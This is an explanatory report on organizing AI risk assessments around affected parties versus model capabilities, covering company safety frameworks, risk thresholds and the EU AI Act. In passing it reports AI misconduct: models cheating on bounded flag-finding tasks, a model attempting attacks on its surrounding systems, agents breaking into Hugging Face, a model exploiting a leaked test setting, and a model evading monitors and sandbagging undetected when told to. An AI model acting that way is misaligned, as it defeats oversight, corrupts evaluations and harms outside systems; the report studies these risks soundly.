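# Organizing AI risk assessments around affected parties instead of model capabilities

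## Two ways to organize a risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is a structured study of the harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and what to do about it. Assessors can start with the model and test what it can do, as AI companies do in their frontier safety frameworks, the policies they publish for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Or they can start with the people who might be harmed and work back to the system, as the European Union's AI Act requires for some uses and as human rights impact assessments and product safety law do more generally.

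An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or computers. Suppose an agent can send email from its owner's account and spend money from its owner's card. Similar products are on the market. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television its owner bought has become cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund claim once the owner approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords.

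A capability report on such an agent would consist of scores for what share of office tasks it finishes, how often it finds a security flaw in a practice network, and how much it could help a novice build a weapon. A report on affected parties would list the owner, who has savings and a reputation to lose; the few hundred people in the owner's address book; the shops and landlords who get the agent's messages; and strangers whose letters are in the inbox. Nobody could work out this list from the scores, or tell from the list whether the agent can talk a bank clerk into a transfer.

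### The chain from capability to harm

Several links lie between a test score and an injured person.

| Link | Question for the assessor | The agent with email and a card |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What is the system able to do? | Write a persuasive message, complete a payment |
| Propensity | What does it tend to do? | Pay without waiting for approval when a deadline is near |
| Deployment | Who runs it, with what tools and limits? | One inbox, one card, a spending cap |
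| Exposure | Which people and systems can a hazard reach? | The owner, 300 contacts, any online shop |
| Harm | What happens to them, and how bad is it? | Lost money, a leaked medical letter |
| Remedy | Who can repair or compensate the damage? | The bank, the shop, the agent's maker |

An assessor who starts with capability has good evidence about the top of this table but must infer the rest. Looking only at capability makes it easy to overlook a mediocre model that a million people trust with their bank accounts. An assessor who starts with affected parties knows most about exposure and harm but must infer what the system can do and how it will behave. This assessor can also miss victims nobody thought to list, which is a real danger with a general-purpose system because its owner can use it for almost anything.

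Propensity needs separate treatment because a model that can do something may never do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the difference mathematically. In a standard model of test-taking, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers that chance. For a propensity, θ measures the propensity instead, and the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), then rescales the result, so that success is likely only when θ lies between l and u. One example offers a choice between a sure $10, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, at $15, but a reckless system tries for the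 $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, even if both can calculate the averages. Across six families of language models, measures of capability and propensity together predicted behavior better than either did alone.

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models cheat. They asked models to find a hidden "flag" within stated limits, and counted any banned or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. Over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reported that more capable models were not more prone to cheating. The institute's researchers attributed much of the difference to how developers train their models. An assessor with only capability scores could not have predicted these rates.

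Further down the chain of events, people other than the developer can also affect how much harm occurs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) follows a case of spear phishing, which is fraudulent email tailored to its recipient. A developer releases a model, and a criminal uses it to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer. One message works, and the criminal gets into the company's files, which is the initial harm. The wider impact comes when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state. The company could have made its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), trained staff to spot such messages (defense), or planted false documents among the real ones to make the theft less useful (remedy). Each of these measures would change the expected damage without changing the model's score on any test.

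### Weidinger's three layers

Much of the vocabulary for the later links comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts safety evaluations into three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators test the model and its parts, including training data and filters. At the human interaction layer, they study effects on people who use the system or come across its output, and on the workers who label its data. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

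Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the scheme with misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether anyone believes the errors depends on the reader, the setting, and whether the product labels its content as synthetic, so evaluators have to study readers. Whether the errors damage public knowledge depends on other factors, such as whether there are institutions that check facts. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", and they take this reasoning from system safety, a branch of engineering in which accidents come from interactions among parts and people as well as from broken parts. The layers are not ranked by importance, and evaluators can work on all of them at once.

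The team also collected every relevant evaluation it knew of up to October 10, 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few studied human interaction or systemic impact. One likely reason is that companies mostly published capability tests when they announced new models. The count is three years old, and the scheme, which was designed for systems that produce text, images, audio and video, predates agents that hold accounts and spend money. It has no obvious layer for a person whose server an agent breaks into but who never sees any output.

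### Kinds of affected party

An affected party is anyone whose life, health, rights, property or systems an AI system may harm, whether or not they use it. The user operates the system, and the deployer is the organization that uses it in its own work. If a letting agency gives the email agent to its staff, the agency is the deployer and the staff are the users. If the staff let the agent rank applications for a flat, each applicant is a person subject to a decision.

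An outsider is an affected party who is not the developer, the deployer or the user. Strictly, the applicants are outsiders too, but the agency has their names and can tell them about the ranking and hear an appeal. The owner of a website that the agent overloads with requests has no such relationship with anyone involved, and may never learn which system was responsible. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the consent of the affected individuals among the grounds on which a risk may count as acceptable. Users can consent, at least in principle, by accepting the terms of service, but outsiders have had no chance to do so.

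Two other groups, society at large and future people, have no individual members whom an assessor could contact. Society at large is harmed by damage to something people share, such as trust in email or a working payment system. Future people have to live with any damage that nobody can undo.

### Expected harm

Not every definition of risk has room for all these groups. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast two international standards. In ISO 31000, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an organization's objectives need not include the welfare of strangers. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, the parent of many product safety standards, risk combines the probability and the severity of harm to people. The second definition leads to a simple sum. For one scenario over a set period, such as a year:

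Expected harm = Σ p(g) × n(g) × s(g), added up over every affected group g

Here p(g) is the probability that the event reaches the group, n(g) is the number of people exposed, and s(g) is the average severity per exposed person if the event reaches them. An assessor repeats the sum for each scenario. This fits the older description of risk that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes from safety engineering: what can happen, how likely it is, and with what consequences.

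As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance in a year that a malicious email tricks the agent into paying a fraudster $500 and forwarding the scam to all 300 of its owner's contacts, who lose $10 each on average. The owner's term is 0.01 × 1 × $500, or $5. The contacts' term is 0.01 × 300 × $10, or $30. If the owner restricts the agent to emailing five approved addresses, the contacts' term drops to 50 cents and the total drops from $35 to $5.50, although the model and its scores on capability tests stay the same.

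Such a test helps estimate part of the sum, mainly p. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits a scenario into the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt runs to completion, and the size of the resulting harm. A better model raises the probability of completion. It may also raise the frequency, by letting less skilled attackers try or letting each attacker try more often. How far it does so depends on the attackers, the targets and their defenses, which a test of the model doesn't measure. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes breaking each path from capability to damage into measurable steps and quantifying each one, so that a test result is used to estimate particular steps rather than the whole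 path.

The sum, however, treats a remote chance of a vast disaster as equal to a near-certain small loss whenever likelihood times severity is the same, and adding the groups together hides which of them bear the most risk. Regulators in other industries correct for both problems. Koessler and colleagues note that limits on fatalities usually pair several likelihoods with several severities instead of using one average, and that US oil and gas facilities face stricter limits where schools, hospitals or prisons are at risk. Severity is also hard to express in a single unit. Human rights practitioners score how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo.

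### Thresholds on capability, risk and harm

Turning an assessment into a decision requires a threshold, which can be set on any of three scales. A capability threshold is a specified level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

A risk threshold is a limit on estimated likelihood and severity together. Koessler and colleagues give a possible form for AI: a system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. Other industries set specific numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and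 as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A harm threshold sets how bad an outcome must be to count, regardless of its probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53, in Jackson and colleagues' summary, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An event that kills 200 people would meet SB 53's threshold for deaths but not OpenAI's.

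Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the most principled basis for deciding whether to release a model, because they directly concern harm to society and allow a cyberattack and an epidemic to be measured in the same units. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that must keep its estimate below a threshold has a reason to underestimate. They recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to decide where to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds from day to day. Companies have mostly adopted only the capability thresholds. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that frontier safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a capability threshold set without an estimate of likelihood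 can be too strict when attackers have no access to the model or society has strengthened its defenses. It can also be too loose if a system below the threshold reaches many people.

### Where the approaches overlap

The two approaches start from different places but often overlap. Companies choose which capabilities to test by first imagining a disaster. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, analysts may start from a catastrophe such as a biological attack and ask how a model could contribute, or start from a model's abilities and ask how someone could misuse them. Good threat modeling usually does both. Some tests also measure how much a model helps people carry out an attack. In a threat simulation, which the Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes, novices attempt the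 core steps of an attack with and without the model, and evaluators compare their success. Assessors who start from affected people also need to know how well the system performs, because they cannot estimate the harm to a rejected tenant without knowing how often it gets applications wrong.

The overlap is narrower than it looks, because capability testing is designed around very large disasters. The Frontier Model Forum says the frameworks are for severe, large-scale risks, with economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars as a rough guide, and leaves other harms to companies' broader policies. A forwarded scam that takes $10 each from a few hundred people would not come up in that testing.

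## Company safety frameworks built on capability thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was first published in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document from December 2023. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but some state laws now require large developers to have one. In all three, the company imagines a disaster, describes the capability a model would need to contribute to it, tests for that capability, judges whether the model has it, and strengthens its safeguards if it does.

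### From threat model to safeguard

OpenAI's handling of biological weapons risk in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows the steps. The threat model is a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known pathogen. A model reaches the framework's High threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI believes the novice's main obstacle is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, so it tests whether the model can supply that skill. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers four such tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance. Reaching it suggests the model may have the ability being tested.

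| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Repairing published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Repairing unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In the last column, OpenAI counts each refusal as a success, because Astra is trained to refuse many dangerous questions even when it may know the answers, and an attacker might find a way past the refusals. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but it exceeded the one for tacit knowledge only with this adjustment. OpenAI suspected that two of those tests had become too easy to be informative, but still treated the model as High as a precaution.

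Staff compile such scores in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to the harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk. The committee makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Assessors therefore consider deployment, a later step between capability and harm, only for abilities that have passed a threshold.

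Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High requires safeguards before release. A model rated Critical, the next level up, also requires them during development, because it could do harm inside the company or if it were stolen. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and pairs them with alert thresholds, which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches the critical level.

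### The thresholds and the harms behind them

The companies agree about weapons and AI research and differ on most of the rest.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons; or replaces the rare experts needed for new ones | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or does all the engineering unaided | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
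| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | Replaces all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research | Speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or automates a research team |
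| Models acting against their developers | Could carry out sabotage in a setting where people rely on it heavily | Under study, no threshold | Reasons well enough to undermine human control |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | No threshold since 2025 | Changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings enough to add severe expected harm |

A threshold can be hard to define even when the concern behind it is clear. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires twice the usual rate of progress. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling that rate means making two normal years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. In July 2026 the company added that a constant pace does not count, even if progress would have slowed badly without AI's help. It conceded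 that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends partly on how a model is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, currently mostly models working inside AI companies. A model could therefore meet the threshold when used at Anthropic but not when used in a shopping app.

Each list reflects a decision about which harms are severe enough to include. OpenAI defines severity by casualties and dollar losses. Anthropic gives no general number. Its policy concerns the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. For new biological and chemical weapons, it sets a more specific threshold of an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

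OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the model to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm reaches the line of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of 2021.
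- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could repair it.

These criteria led OpenAI to drop persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers needed solutions across society. It moved the subject to its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Anthropic similarly leaves concerns short of catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

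Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both companies were considering the same kind of ability, but they disagreed about whether its effects could be severe enough to warrant a threshold and whether a safety framework was the right place to address them, which no model test could have settled.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, which was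 still in development. It had a few days of internal test results and the opinions of experts. OpenAI did not yet claim that Astra had the ability, but the doubt was enough to bring in stricter controls.

By September 1 the company had firmer evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets toward taking control. Astra scored 100%, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it made no progress on the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two zero-days (previously unknown flaws).

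In the hardest tests, described in the system card, experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it only for safety and to check the results. After 29 hours, Astra could run its own commands outside the protective sandbox of a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual defenses, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took 12 more hours. Astra also gained control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

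Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-day vulnerabilities in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether Astra met the definition therefore depended on what counts as "hardened" and how many systems count as "many". Given this uncertainty, OpenAI chose the higher rating.

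After the rating, OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted copies of the model, and paused any internal Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. It also monitored the model's reasoning and actions whenever Astra used tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. It had also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The threshold was only part of the reason for these changes, since some were a response to the July break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

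Before release, OpenAI also had to show that the safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. A small group of testers got the advanced security features first. OpenAI also tested the models' propensity to attack by giving them very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The case for release also relied on this propensity evidence, although the threshold is defined only by ability.

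The episode also showed how much the framework leaves to the company's judgment. At the Critical level, OpenAI was supposed to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Instead, it paused part of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on August 18, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated to 2023.

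AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the test for safeguards as too vague. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that could describe the right standard for any level of danger. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards met this test. In *Safety overview* (2026), the company disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI weighed this against evidence that Astra broke fewer rules. That may have been a reasonable trade-off, but the framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree with it.

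### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy worked much like OpenAI's. It defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In Version 3.0, announced on February 24, Anthropic (2026) dropped that promise and stopped using fixed levels to plan for future models.

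Anthropic had found lists of controls too rigid for capabilities that no model yet had. Its test results were also getting harder to interpret. Earlier that month, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold then in force for AI research, but admitted that such judgments were becoming more difficult and more subjective than it liked. It gave up its promise to pause for a different reason. If one developer pauses and its rivals do not, the least careful companies set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to doing the latter alone.

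The thresholds remain, but the main product is now a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each threat model, the company presents its evidence about what its models can do and how they behave, describes its safeguards and how well they work, and estimates the remaining risk. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If the argument depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models would pose much of the danger anyway, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

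Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, shows how this works for the danger that a model secretly acts against its developers. The argument has eight main claims. One, about capability, is that the models probably have no strong covert abilities. Another, about propensity, is that the models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Others are about safeguards, which Anthropic expects would probably contain most of what could still go wrong. The conclusion can hold even if one claim is weak, so a more capable model can still count as low risk if the other evidence is good. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the report's treatment of automated research and weapons less formal than its treatment of misalignment.

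According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones.

The most telling change concerned biological weapons. Anthropic runs filters, called classifiers, that should stop a model from helping anyone build one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that those filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. When the company found out, it revised its February verdict on known weapons for the worse. The models' capabilities had not changed, but Anthropic had learned who had been able to use them without a filter, which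 a capability score does not measure.

METR, an independent evaluator, received a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So two well-informed assessors could agree about the risk and still disagree about the threshold. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

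OpenAI has also moved beyond a single capability check. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release.

Risk Reports cover more of the chain from capability to harm than the old safety levels did, but they bind Anthropic less. An outsider can easily check whether a company followed a rule against deploying without certain controls, but judging a 186-page argument that the remaining risk is low takes an expert with access to private data. Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report covers a model above its AI research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the report, though its trust can also request one.

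### The case for starting with capability

On August 7, Astra had no customers, so nobody had yet come to harm from using it. An assessor looking for affected parties would have had little to study. But OpenAI's staff could measure what the model could do, tell the public, and add safeguards before release. Capability thresholds are attractive mainly because they work while the developer can still change the model or hold it back.

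Capability thresholds also suit a product with no fixed purpose. Nobody can list every use of a general model, but an evaluator can run the same tests on each new version and compare the results. Ability is also easier to measure than risk, which is why Koessler and colleagues favor capability thresholds for everyday decisions. An assessor estimating the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks on hospitals would need to know how many criminals will try and how good the hospitals' defenses are, whereas testing whether a model can break into a browser takes only a browser and some computing time.

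The case for capability thresholds is strongest for harms that can't be undone. Makers of most products can learn from accidents and recall faulty goods, but no company can recall an epidemic or the stolen weights of a model, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief with a copy can run it without the developer's filters, account checks and monitors. The damage then depends mainly on the model's ability and the thief's resources, so testing that ability with the refusals switched off gives a sensible estimate of the worst case. This reasoning has little force for harms that build up from many small events, because companies can see the early cases and correct course.

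Capability thresholds give early warning only of the dangers they cover. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had never rated a model Critical. The incident depended on what the agents chose to attack as well as on how skilled they were.

### Is safety a property of a model?

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers are wrong to treat safety as a property of the model. For example, a marketer and a criminal can make the same request for a persuasive email, and the dangerous part may be a link that the sender adds later, so the model cannot distinguish the two uses. If its developer trains it to refuse, honest users lose a tool and criminals find another one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as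 email filters.

Astra supports much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The same model output, such as a zero-day in a browser, may help a defender who reports it or a criminal who exploits it. OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found so that the software's makers could fix them. Astra's published scores come from a configuration for approved security work, and ordinary users get a more restricted version of the same model. Even the head of Anthropic accepts part of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. That view still leaves the work of preventing harm to the developer, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would leave most of it to the people who run the systems under attack.

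The disagreement is about how good those outside defenses are. Email providers block fraudulent messages every day, and a bank can often reverse a payment. OpenAI sees few safeguards in society against a new and highly contagious pathogen, so a barrier at the model may be one of the few that exist. The objection also applies better to misuse than to a model that acts against instructions, since a tendency to do so comes partly from the model's training. Narayanan and Kapoor consider adversarial testing useful as an early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. They can accept much of the testing in these frameworks while denying that a good result makes a model safe.

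### How good are the measurements?

In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI governance, identified six measurement problems in companies' safety frameworks and proposed ways to make their assessments more valid and reliable. A valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable one gives similar results when repeated.

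The Astra system card gives examples of tests with validity problems. One biology test asked models which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without revealing that exactly one would. Some unfinished versions of Astra inferred this from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting in the test software, and OpenAI retired the test. For three newer tests of Critical biological ability, OpenAI found thresholds hard to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all three thresholds, but the reliability of that result depends on how well the thresholds were set.

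Companies rely on low scores when they decide that a model needs no extra safeguards, but these scores are harder to trust when a model can recognize a test. In experiments where researchers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without being detected. This does not show that Astra held back in its real evaluations, but it makes a low score weaker evidence than it used to be.

OpenAI responds to doubtful tests by treating every score as a lower bound and leaning toward the higher rating, as it did with Astra in both biology and cybersecurity. This protects against underestimating a model but makes the thresholds less informative. If a company assumes the ability is there, its release decision depends on the safeguards, which are no easier to measure than the ability itself.

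The frameworks also do badly by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development and had no systematic way to look for risks they had not thought of.

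The study graded written policies, so a company with careful staff but a thin policy would score badly. It also came before Anthropic's rewrite and the Astra decision. But its finding about unknown risks still applies, because a company can only set a capability threshold for a danger that someone has already described.

### Harms below the line

Company frameworks leave out some well-known dangers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) gives surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as examples of harms that the frameworks neglect. An image generator that makes nude pictures of strangers would plausibly cause harm, and evaluators could measure how well it does so. Victims may never be able to remove the pictures from the internet. This harm would still fail OpenAI's severity test, because each image hurts one person and the total does not amount to thousands of deaths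 or grave injuries.

A framework for catastrophes is only one of a company's policies. OpenAI's usage rules and safety training cover many smaller harms, and the Astra system card reports how the model handles self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content when the user is under 18. A narrow framework can also be useful, because a committee that must consider every possible harm may give too little attention to the worst ones. But results on harms outside the framework can't trigger a High or Critical rating or the duties that come with it. A model that cost ten million people $1,000 each would do $10 billion in damage, which is well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm of hundreds of billions of dollars.

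## The EU AI Act's assessment of effects on people's rights

Since December 2, 2026, EU law has banned some AI systems that make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The companies' safety frameworks leave this harm out. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban to the EU's AI Act of 2024. Developers may still build the technical ability to make such images, but they may not sell a system that is meant to make them, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards.

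Most of the Act's rules depend on what people do with a system. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarizes the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The maker of software that ranks job applicants therefore has duties under the Act even if the model inside it is old and weak. The risks include harm to health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, equal treatment and asylum. For high-risk uses, the Act requires an assessment from the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and from some deployers. Neither duty applies before December 2, 2027.

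### How the Act sorts systems by use

Article 5 prohibits certain practices, including social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. How the Act treats a system often depends on where it is used. The Act generally bans emotion recognition software in workplaces and schools but treats the same software as high-risk in policing or migration.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The annex lists specific uses in each of eight areas.

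| Area in Annex III | Example of a high-risk use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognizing emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Keeping an electricity supply safe |
| Education and training | Deciding who gets into a school |
| Employment | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services and benefits | Scoring credit, deciding who gets public benefits |
| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable evidence is |
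| Migration, asylum and borders | Examining asylum claims |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a court research facts and law |

Article 6(3) then takes some systems off this list. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
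- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's judgment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exception never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or behavior.

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, and must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus dropped the short summary of this reasoning from the database entry, but authorities can still request the full assessment. The public cannot see entries for policing, migration, asylum or border control.

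In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warned that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. One of FRA's examples is software that analyzes an asylum seeker's speech to help establish where they come from. A provider might call this preparatory work, because an official makes the final decision. But if the analysis is wrong and the official does not notice, someone entitled to asylum could be denied it.

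### The provider's assessment under Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns once the system is on the market, and adopt measures to address the risks. It must test the system against metrics chosen in advance, and any remaining risk must be one it judges acceptable.

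Article 9's risk assessment is manageable because it is tied to the system's intended purpose. A company that sells credit-scoring software should foresee that some banks will trust the score too much, or apply it to people unlike those in the training data. It does not have to ask whether the software could help someone make a pathogen. The assessment also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This excludes much of what the deployer controls, such as how many staff a bank assigns to complaints.

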